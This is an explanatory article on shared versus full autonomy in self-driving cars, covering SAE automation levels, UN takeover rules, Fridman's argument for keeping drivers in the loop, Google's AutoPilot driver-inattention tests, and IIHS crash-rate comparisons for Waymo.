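# Keeping Humans in the Control Loop of Semi-Autonomous Vehicles: Shared Autonomy and Situation Awareness

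## Cars that share the driving with a person

A semi-autonomous vehicle can steer, brake and accelerate by itself but relies on a human driver for part of the task. Shared autonomy is the view that carmakers should aim for such cars, with the car doing much of the driving while the driver stays involved and responsible. The rival goal is full autonomy, in which the car does all the driving and nobody in it needs to watch or intervene. Lex Fridman, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the best-known statement of shared autonomy in 2018. In Fridman's version, driver and car must "jointly maintain sufficient situation awareness to maintain control of the vehicle". Situation awareness, a term from the study of pilots, drivers and other operators, means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what happens next.

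### Driving as a control loop

A person driving an ordinary car repeats the same cycle over and over. The driver sees a cyclist ahead, understands that the cyclist is about to swerve round a parked van, decides to hang back, lifts off the accelerator, and looks again to see whether the gap has opened. The second look feeds the result of one action into the next decision, so a driver who brakes too gently can brake harder a moment later. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a control loop; a thermostat and a heater form a much simpler one.

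Regulators have had to define what the cycle contains. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for much of the world. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines "dynamic control" to include steering and speed, monitoring the road, responding to events in traffic, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. Engineers call much the same list the "dynamic driving task". SAE International (2016), the engineering body behind the standard vocabulary, excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from that task.

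A person is in the loop when they take part in this cycle, either by working the controls or by following the traffic closely enough to step in. When a car steers and keeps its distance by itself, the driver no longer needs to use their hands and feet but should still watch the traffic and judge when to intervene. A driver who neither works the controls nor follows the traffic this closely is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. UNECE similarly defines a disengaged driver as one whom the system determines to be unable, at that moment, to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene.

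### The SAE levels

Most discussion of automated cars uses the six levels, numbered 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in who watches the road while the system is on and who is the fallback, meaning who takes over the driving or gets the car to safety when the system fails or reaches conditions it cannot handle.

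| Level | Name | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Driver | Driver | A car whose only automatic function is emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial automation | Driver | Driver | Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Car | Driver, when asked | Cars with conditional approval in China |
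| 4 | Driverless operation (SAE: "high driving automation") | Car | Car | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Full automation | Car | Car | None |

The two questions have the same answers for Levels 0, 1 and 2, which differ in how much the car does. At Level 1 it handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both at once. Automatic emergency braking stays at Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Levels 4 and 5 also have the same answers, but a Level 4 car drives itself only in certain places and conditions, while a Level 5 car would do so wherever a person could.

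The driver's role changes most in the middle of the scale. Even if a Level 2 car handles a whole motorway journey without a mistake, its driver must watch throughout, because the driver may have to take control "with or without warning", according to *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A Level 3 driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving. A Level 4 car does not require anyone to respond.

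A Level 3 car still needs a person on call because, according to SAE International, driving and fallback are separate abilities. The system can perform the whole driving task in the conditions its engineers planned for, but it may be unable to handle every failure or every way those conditions can end.

The levels describe features rather than whole cars, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses. Because a feature may be switched off or unavailable, the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village. The levels also describe the role that designers intend for the driver, whatever the driver actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. An older SAE summary sheet, *automated driving*, presents the levels as descriptive and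 technical, with no legal force and no implied order of arrival on the market. Fridman considers them a poor guide to designing a car.

### Where a system works, and how it stops

Every system now in use at Level 3 or above has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its engineers designed it for. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, had an unusually clear operating domain. Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that in the United States it worked on certain stretches of highway in Nevada and California, at up to 40 miles per hour, in daylight and good weather, where the car could read the lane markings. Any of these conditions can change during a trip, such as when dusk falls, rain starts, or a traffic jam clears and the other cars speed up to 65 miles per hour.

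When that happens, the driver should take over. If the driver does not, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping itself as safely as circumstances allow. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the international rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the present one allows up to 130 km/h.

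Under these rules, the car first issues a takeover request. For an event the car can foresee, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It may begin to stop itself no sooner than ten seconds after the request, or immediately if there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself. Otherwise it stops in its current lane. It then stays where it stopped until a person moves it.

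At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at the target rate then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The stop is gentle, but it may well leave the car stationary in a live motorway lane, so "minimal risk" means the least risk available at that moment. Although a Level 3 car can stop itself, it still depends on its driver, because a prompt response is by far the better outcome. UNECE's rules require even a Level 2 car to stop itself if the driver ignores its warnings, though that driver should have been watching all along. A driverless car has no driver to respond, so it has no better outcome to wait for.

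### What is on the road in late 2026

Partial automation is the kind of automation most car buyers encounter. The more ambitious systems now work in town as well as on motorways. Mercedes promises door-to-door driving with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which a reviewer tried in San Francisco traffic in November (Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*). It changes lanes, makes turns, crosses junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road throughout. Mercedes calls this "Level 2++", a label that SAE's scheme does not include. Other systems, including General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected highways, but they are still Level 2 because the driver has to keep watching.

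Conditional automation is rare, and in Europe and the United States it became rarer during 2026. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, the pioneer, won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached American customers in late 2023 as the only Level 3 system on sale there. Mercedes paused it in January 2026, leaving American buyers with no Level 3 system. A company spokesperson quoted by Dnistran said that Drive Pilot did not have "much benefits" for customers and that a more useful system would follow in two or three years. By November, Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, had told journalists that the company instead planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars some time after 2030, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026)).

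BMW, the other German maker with a Level 3 system on sale, has left it out of the facelifted 7 Series. The company cites weak demand but is continuing development (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, then shelved it before putting it on sale. An August article on the same Chinese portal, 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), cites the analysis firm Mobility Global's explanation that Level 3 works in too few places, costs too much, and gets too little use to pay for itself. The article adds that makers take on part of the liability when the car is driving, along with the cost of proving that the system can handle rare events.

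The weak demand may not reveal much about drivers. Drive Pilot cost American owners $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, and it worked mainly in slow daytime traffic. People who turned it down may still want to look away from the road at 120 km/h on a long journey.

China may supply a better test, because its government and carmakers are moving in the opposite direction. The government granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). It has also published the country's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 (TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Volkswagen obtained a permit in October to test Level 3 cars on public roads in the city of Hefei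 and wants the technology ready by 2027. In early December, the Chinese carmaker BYD received a permit for speeds up to 120 km/h, nearly twice Drive Pilot's limit (TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). Both permits cover only testing, so neither company can sell the feature yet.

Driverless taxis have become an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached 14 cities in September 2026 when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's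 data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there, so these figures are better evidence of the service's scale than of its efficiency, and they don't measure its safety.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals.

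For the person in the car, one division among automation levels 0 to 5 matters more than the others, although the numbering makes the steps look equal. Newly Possible draws this division by sorting trips instead of technology. On some trips, a person must drive, or be ready to drive when prompted, to keep the trip safe. On others, the car may prompt a person to drive, but only so that they reach their destination, so a missed prompt causes a delay rather than danger. Partial and conditional automation belong to the first kind. However good their software becomes, the safety of these cars depends partly on what a person is doing or can quickly start to do, whereas a driverless car has to be safe with nobody in it.

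## The argument for shared autonomy, premise by premise

Fridman makes his case for keeping a driver with a short paper and a prototype car. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) rejects three ideas behind the popular view of self-driving cars: that driving is easy, that humans are bad at it, and that humans and automation don't mix well. He argues that driving is "in fact very difficult", that people are "in fact great drivers", and that getting them to collaborate with a machine is "an achievable and worthy goal".

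The third disagreement matters most. Even if driving is extremely hard and people are superb at it, a car that shares the work would still be dangerous if this made its driver careless.

### Seven principles and a prototype

Fridman turns these views into seven design principles:

1. Shared autonomy: keep the driver in the loop, and solve the interaction between driver and car perfectly even if the car's own perception and control stay imperfect.
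2. Learning from data: build every component so that it keeps improving from recordings of unusual cases.
3. Human sensing: track the driver's gaze, mental load, activity and posture at least as rigorously as the road outside.
4. Shared perception and control: use what the car detects to inform the driver of what the system can and cannot do.
5. Deep personalisation: let each car adapt to its own driver from the first trip onwards.
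6. Imperfect by design: put effort into communicating the system's limitations instead of into removing them.
7. System-level experience: optimise the whole car for safety and enjoyment, not each component by itself.

The engineering bet behind the list is clearest in a table of the standards that fifteen technologies must reach before wide deployment. A "good" technology can leave the rarest 1% of cases unsolved, while an "exceptional" one must solve those too. For shared autonomy, Fridman asks only for "good" sensors, maps, scene perception, motion control, planning and other road-facing technologies, but for "exceptional" driver sensing, driver communication, collaboration and personalisation. For full autonomy, the standards are reversed.

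Shared autonomy therefore has its own last 1% of difficult cases, which involve the driver. Sunglasses can keep the camera from seeing a driver's eyes, and a driver can look straight at the road while thinking about a quarrel at work. Fridman proposes to exchange one set of rare cases for another because he believes the second set is easier.

Fridman's prototype, the Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle, uses cameras and neural networks. It estimates the driver's gaze, mental load and activity 30 times a second, displays the scene as its software interprets it, and transfers control to and from the driver by voice or by a turn of the steering wheel. Veoneer, a supplier of car-safety electronics, supported the work. Fridman presents the car as an illustration of the principles and reports no trial with ordinary drivers.

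In a demonstration video from MIT, Fridman types a tweet at the wheel on a closed test track. A second safety driver aboard can stop the car by pressing a button. A synthetic voice tells Fridman he appears distracted and offers to take over. He accepts and keeps typing. Later the car stops by itself for a pedestrian, who is a member of the team.

This is hard to reconcile with the table. The car takes control because the driver is not watching the road, so while he types, nobody covers the rare cases that "good" perception can't handle. This may still be better than letting him type and steer at once. But to take over safely on a public street, the car needs something close to the exceptional perception that Fridman says only full autonomy requires.

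### The argument in five steps

With some filling out from his other work of the period, Fridman's three claims give the following argument:

1. Driving among people is hard.
2. People are good at it.
3. Machines can handle the ordinary cases but not, so far, the last rare ones.
4. Engineers can get driver and car to cooperate, with the driver covering what the car cannot handle.
5. So carmakers should keep the driver.

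In *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017) support the first premise with the example of the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for autonomous vehicles run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Six of the eleven finalists finished the course, the winner at an average of 15 miles per hour, and many observers declared the driving problem solved. But the only people on the course that day were the professional drivers of 30 other cars. Ordinary streets also have pedestrians and cyclists, who communicate with drivers through small movements and glances. In an MIT lecture, *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), Fridman adds that a driver must predict where a pedestrian will walk and sometimes also assert a claim to the road, taking a small risk by not slowing down.

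Waymo, the leading company in full autonomy, agrees with the first premise, that driving is hard. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company published a blog post in August to counter the idea that newer AI offers a quick route to safe self-driving. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since strict standards favour the firm with the longest record, as Axios points out. The premise does little to distinguish supporters of shared autonomy from supporters of full autonomy, because people who accept it can conclude either that driving needs a human or that it needs a much better machine.

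Both sides cite the same safety record for human drivers. In the lecture, Fridman puts it at one death for every 80 to 100 million miles of manual driving. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car programme, counts 33,000 road deaths a year in the United States. The two figures are consistent, because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. Any one trip is very unlikely to kill anybody, but the total is still appalling. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, attributes 94% of crashes to human error in a speech (Waymo, 2019). That figure is weaker evidence against human drivers than it sounds, because people do nearly all the driving and so make nearly all the mistakes, and because it leaves out every crash that a driver prevented.

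The second premise has a larger gap. The safety record comes from people who were steering and braking themselves, whereas the driver in Fridman's scheme spends much of the time watching a machine do it. Skill at driving does not guarantee skill at monitoring. Fridman and colleagues concede that drivers are at times distracted, drowsy or drunk even when they have the whole driving task to keep them busy.

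Google's history supports the third premise. Its founders asked a small team to make a car drive ten difficult routes around San Francisco, each 160 kilometres long, without human intervention. By Waymo's account, the team started in 2009 and succeeded within about a year. A first driverless ride on public roads followed only in 2015, and Waymo (2017) then announced test cars with nobody in the driver's seat in one part of the Phoenix area. Google spent some of the intervening time on a motorway product it abandoned, but it still took seven more years after the team's success before the company would regularly leave the seat empty. In MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, Avinash Balachandran of the Toyota Research Institute describes the same pattern, saying that reaching 90% of a capability is relatively easy and getting from 90 to 100 is very hard.

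Researchers still build on this premise. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that humans should take part in driving because labelling training data is costly and fully autonomous systems cannot cope with unknown situations.

The fourth premise is the least secure, and Fridman's seven principles are mostly an attempt to make it true. His colleagues at MIT have continued this work. Gershon (2026), who studies drivers there, writes that the biggest challenges to emerge in real use concern people's "attention, habits, trust, fatigue, reactions, and expectations". She thinks most systems are still designed on the assumption that drivers will adapt to them. Drivers do adapt, but not always as the designers intended. This supports Fridman's view that these problems deserve the most attention more than it supports his optimism about solving them.

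Some engineers have since given the car more authority. In *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a framework for combining human and machine plans, the software responds to a driver's intervention by weighing the driver's apparent intention against the scene, its own plans and its uncertainty. It then selects the plan it rates safest and most suitable, so the driver's input does not automatically override the car. Fridman's premise is that the driver compensates for the car's limitations. In this framework the car also compensates for the driver's, so safety depends partly on how well the software judges the driver.

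### The case for removing the driver

Google first tried something close to shared autonomy. After the ten routes, its first product idea, known internally as "AutoPilot", was a car that would drive itself on freeways, hands off, while the driver kept watch. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how the company tested it with Google employees from outside the project, who used modified Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew that cameras were recording them.

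The testers loved the car. One woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. Urmson says there were 100 testers and that their training took two hours. He recalls a Porsche driver who called the idea stupid at first but ended up saying that everyone should have one.

The recordings showed inattentive drivers. One man travelling at 65 miles per hour turned round to search the back of the car, found his laptop and used it to charge his phone. In his speech, Krafcik also described one driver who texted and one who put on make-up. Another fell asleep at 90 kilometres per hour, and Google shut the project down after a few weeks of testing. The company's written account dates the start of the tests to autumn 2012, while both talks place the tests in 2013. Fortune (2015) traces the written account to Google's monthly report for October 2015. The videos stayed private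 for two more years. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, when Krafcik showed them to reporters, he gave a second reason for abandoning the product: drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

This story is vivid but weak evidence. Neither the written account nor the two talks give the share of testers who misbehaved, or compare them with the same people in their ordinary cars, where drivers also text. Google had also already based its programme on the conclusion by the time it told the story. But the conditions favoured attention. The testers were trained, had promised in writing to watch the road, knew the car was experimental, and were on camera. If some of them still fell asleep or went looking for a laptop, untrained customers are unlikely to do better.

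The episode also undercuts one of Fridman's replies. In *Self-Driving Cars* he doubts that people must lose vigilance, partly because most of the experiments take place in laboratories, where a student waits for a dot to appear on a screen. He suggests that people may behave differently when their own lives are at stake, but that was already true of Google's employees, who were on a real freeway. Fridman has better evidence from his study of Tesla owners using Autopilot, a different system from Google's.

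Google did not, however, test the car that Fridman proposes. Its cameras let the engineers see what drivers were doing, but none of the three accounts describes a car that detected when a driver looked away and responded. The company considered features to keep drivers engaged, but chose to build a car that would not need the driver's attention. Its tests are good evidence that instructions, promises and a camera are not enough to keep drivers attentive, but they do not show whether a much more capable driver-sensing system would be.

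Urmson concluded from this experience that drivers become less reliable as the technology improves. If that is right, carmakers cannot reach safety by gradually improving a supervised car, because each improvement weakens the supervision that the car still needs. On this argument, they should take the person out of the loop altogether and design for an empty driver's seat from the beginning. The argument assumes that people are bad at watching a car drive, but not that they are bad at driving.

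Urmson's other arguments are of mixed quality. One compares how often a driver-assistance system and a self-driving car have to do the right thing. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so a driver-assistance system has to do the right thing about that often. A self-driving car makes ten or so decisions a second, or about 1,000 a mile, so it has to be right 100 million times as often. Urmson likens this gap to the one between his own running speed and the speed of light. But most of those decisions are trivial, and the car can usually correct a slip with its next decision, a tenth of a second later. The calculation is also an odd argument against shared autonomy, since it measures how much harder the machine's job becomes without a driver.

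His point about uncertainty is stronger. A driver-assistance system cannot brake every time a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, because drivers would not tolerate a car that kept braking for nothing. A self-driving car can slow down, look again and then decide. Urmson's example is a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on a street in Mountain View, California. Nobody had prepared the car for that, but it slowed down and drove on safely. This bears on Fridman's third premise, because a machine need not understand every rare case if it can handle the case safely by being cautious. Caution works better on a quiet street than in a fast motorway lane, where slowing down is itself dangerous.

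Finally, some people cannot drive. Urmson's friend Steve is blind, and his trip to work takes two hours by public transport and lifts from other people, when it would take 30 minutes by car. Krafcik says that in many developed countries more than 20% of adults cannot drive because of poor sight or another disability. Shared autonomy does not help them because it requires a driver.

Both camps make the same comparison. In its 2015 account, Google grants that getting a car to drive itself is hard, and adds that it is "probably just as hard" to make bored or tired people pay attention. Fridman closes his paper by asking which is harder, building a car that drives perfectly or "perfectly managing the trust and attention of a human being". He calls it "far from a close case", and the rest of the paper implies that he thinks managing the person is easier. Neither side measures the two difficulties.

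### Where the logic is loose

The third premise contains the words "so far", so Fridman's conclusion holds only as long as the premise remains true. Fridman and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that people will remain part of the driving task "until these problems are solved" and that it may be decades before most cars on the road are fully autonomous. They published this in 2017, the year Waymo began regular testing with empty driver's seats. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers that way every day. If the crash records support the company's safety claims, the third premise no longer holds on the streets where those taxis operate.

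The premise still holds in some places. Fridman and colleagues thought "full unconstrained vehicle autonomy" was out of reach, and Waymo's service is limited to particular cities. Waymo also deploys its cars only in fleets, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) notes. Nobody can yet buy a car that will drive itself on any road in any weather. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the place as well as the date, and the case for keeping the driver may lapse in central Phoenix long before it lapses on a mountain road in winter. An argument of this kind can justify the design of a car on sale this year, but it can't establish shared autonomy as a permanent goal.

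Fridman's appeal to enjoyment would still apply if the technical problems were solved. He puts enjoyment beside safety in his seventh principle, and in the lecture he predicts that people will adopt autonomous cars for the experience and not because they are safer. Someone who likes driving may want to keep a steering wheel even after machines have become better drivers. That is a good reason to sell a car with a steering wheel, but it does not show that the car is safer with a driver.

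The choice between shared and full autonomy may also be less stark than either side suggests. Fridman recognises only these two categories as useful, and in the lecture he says that a car is not fully autonomous if a person can operate it from a distance, because a human is still in the loop. His table, however, lists remote operation as an optional technology for both categories. Under the lecture's stricter definition, many driverless services would fall somewhere in between, because they rely on people outside the car. Bryan Reimer (2026), who worked with Fridman at MIT, similarly complains in *Robotaxis Aren't as Autonomous as They Seem* that calling these taxis autonomous "flatters the technology" and draws attention away from the system around the vehicle.

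Toyota has tried to avoid the choice. Its Guardian system leaves the driver in control and steps in when it anticipates a crash. Toyota Research Institute (2019) describes the result as a blend of human and machine, with no on-off switch between them. Gill Pratt (2019), who led the work, says Guardian could also run alongside a driverless system as an independent check. In a speech published by Toyota, he made a moral argument for Guardian, saying that because nobody in the industry was close to solving full autonomy, carmakers had a duty to use the technology they had to save lives in the meantime. Urmson accepts that driver assistance can save many lives in the interim.

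Google's objection hardly applies to a car like this, because Guardian's driver is driving and nobody has to supervise a machine that almost never fails. The case for removing the driver is an argument against one way of sharing control, in which the car drives and the person watches. Carmakers sell this arrangement as hands-free driving.

The word "perfectly" is also a problem, because driverless and shared cars only have to be safe enough. Even the new UN rules require a fully automated car only to match a competent human. Without "perfectly", Fridman's question becomes how often the car meets something it cannot handle and how often the driver fails to catch it.

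An example with invented numbers shows how the car's failure rate and the driver's attention interact. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and the driver catches nine in ten of these failures. Together they fail once in 100,000 miles, about as often as Urmson's average driver makes a mistake that leads to a crash. Engineers then improve the car so that it needs intervention only once in 50,000 miles. With so little to do, the driver pays less attention and catches only four failures in ten. Together they now fail once in about 83,000 miles, slightly more often than before. If he had still caught six in ten, they would have failed only once in 125,000 miles. Urmson's rule therefore matters only if attention falls fast enough to cancel the improvement in the car, which has to be tested by experiment. If a system held the driver's attention steady, every improvement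 in the car would make driving safer.

The calculation also assumes that the driver performs as well when the car fails as at other times. Those moments may be unusually difficult, since low sun or fog can impair both cameras and human vision. A driver who misses one hazard in ten on average might miss half of those that the car also misses, and the pair would then miss five times as many hazards as the average suggests. Fridman's fourth premise requires the driver and the car to fail on different occasions. There is some reason to hope that they do, since a person can interpret a police officer's wave and a computer does not get tired.

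In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tested a related idea with two image-recognition networks. They gave both networks the same pictures and referred a picture to a human whenever the networks' top answers differed, which happened for 23.3% of the pictures. The referrals cut the main network's error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%, counting a picture as wrong if the right label was not among the network's five best guesses. Referring the same number of pictures at random would have cut it only to 6.2%, so disagreement was a useful sign of error. The researchers conclude that the networks "do not fail the same way". However, more than a third of the main network's errors were never referred, because the two networks' top answers agreed. The calculation also assumed that the human always gave the right answer.

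They then ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. Using a set of 6,500 handovers from Autopilot to the driver, they could predict with 90.4% accuracy, from the disagreement between the two systems, whether a handover was about to happen. The researchers treated each handover as a situation that a person handled better. A hazard that both Autopilot and the driver missed would have produced no handover to predict, and the fourth premise depends on those cases.

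## Whether a driverless car can operate safely alone among human drivers

Fridman wanted to keep the driver because he thought driving among people was too hard for a machine alone. In 2018 nobody could test that claim properly, since no company had driven enough miles with an empty driver's seat. Waymo has now driven more than 270 million such miles, and its record on the city streets where it operates contradicts his claim. But the cars are not entirely alone, because people in remote offices answer their queries. In Austin in January 2026, a car drove past a school bus that was picking up children because one of these workers had answered a query wrongly.

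### A left turn across traffic

Traffic law sets out who has priority, but drivers often decide among themselves who goes first. Suppose a car in an American city is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The light is green, but there is no green arrow to show that oncoming traffic has been stopped, so the car has to find a gap. The turn takes four seconds, but a van 45 metres away is approaching at 30 miles per hour and will arrive in 3.4 seconds.

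If the van's driver slows to 20 miles per hour, though, the van needs about five seconds and the car can go. Whether the driver slows depends partly on what the car does. The driver may let the car through if it creeps forward, but will probably keep coming if it sits still. Software that predicts what the van will do before choosing a response can make mistakes here, because the response changes what the van does.

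Suppose the van does slow down. Its driver may be giving way, looking for a house number, or reacting to a woman with a pushchair who is stepping onto the crossing that the car is about to drive over. An experienced driver guesses the reason from the angle of the van's wheels, the van driver's face and the way the woman is standing. A wrong guess can cause a crash or leave the car sitting at the junction while the queue behind it grows.

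A driverless car must also handle events that drivers seldom meet. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives the example of a stop sign on the side of a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand, which means something quite different from a stop sign on a post. Each such exception comes up on very few trips, but there are too many for engineers to list in advance.

Urmson responded to such uncertainty with caution. Here, a cautious car would wait for an eight-second gap rather than negotiate with the van's driver, but the driver behind, expecting it to go, might run into it. We need crash records to judge whether this caution is good enough.

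### How many miles proof takes

*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 press release from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, gives the latest figures for deaths on American roads. An estimated 16,750 people died from January to June, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven. The rate for all of 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

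Deaths are so rare per mile that a new fleet can drive a long way without one and still provide little evidence that it is safe. Under the statistical rule of three, a fleet that has driven n miles without a death probably has a true death rate below 3/n per mile. If the true rate is r per mile and deaths happen independently of one another, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn equals 3. A fleet with a death rate of 3/n or more would therefore have had at most a 5% chance of such a record, so one can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

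To show that a fleet is less deadly than the American average, 3/n must be below 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, which takes about 294 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 465 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need almost 60 years to reach the lower figure. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also cites a requirement of hundreds of millions of miles as a reason to test self-driving software in simulation.

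Comparing crash rates gives an answer much sooner. Human drivers in the first four cities where Waymo ran driverless cars have a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles, so a few million miles are enough to reveal a large difference. However, most of these crashes are minor, and a car that avoids minor crashes may not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

### The IIHS comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Their main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. NHTSA required companies to report any contact at all, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report only about half of their crashes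 to the police.

The researchers started with 1,692 company reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicate reports, such as those from both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, about the same crash, left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that had no usable description.

For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

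The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Both rates leave out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. The results by city are less even:

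| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

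Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, and that result is based on two crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 1.9 crashes there. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been about half the human rate.

The overall result depends heavily on which crashes a "reasonable person" would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, a rate of 7.4 per million miles. This is well above the human rate, but comparing the two would be unfair because the human rate leaves out scrapes that people never report. The researchers therefore used their judgement to exclude 308 of Waymo's crashes, often from vague descriptions. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if an ordinary driver would have reported about 139 of those 308.

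An error that large seems unlikely, because Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in only 16% of the crashes they excluded across all companies. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate. Counting injury crashes takes less judgement, and Waymo's rate for those was 81% lower than the human rate.

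Compared with human-driven cars, Waymo's cars had 61% fewer crashes per mile in which one vehicle hit the side of another or the two met at an angle, as happens when a left turn goes wrong. They also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, so the feared increase in these crashes from the cars' patience does not appear. That 40% difference could still be chance, as could the slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, of which there were three.

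Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from every company to compare only the kinds of crash that occur. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the related case of a vehicle turning into another's path, the automated car was stationary at impact in 42% of crashes, compared with 5% for human-driven vehicles in the same position, which is consistent with the automated car waiting. Jang sorted the reports with a language model, which makes mistakes, but it would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes for error to explain their lower share.

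Two features of the comparison favor Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human drivers also include those who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Including them is right for judging whether a driverless car makes the streets safer, but it means the comparison does not show that the car drives better than an attentive person.

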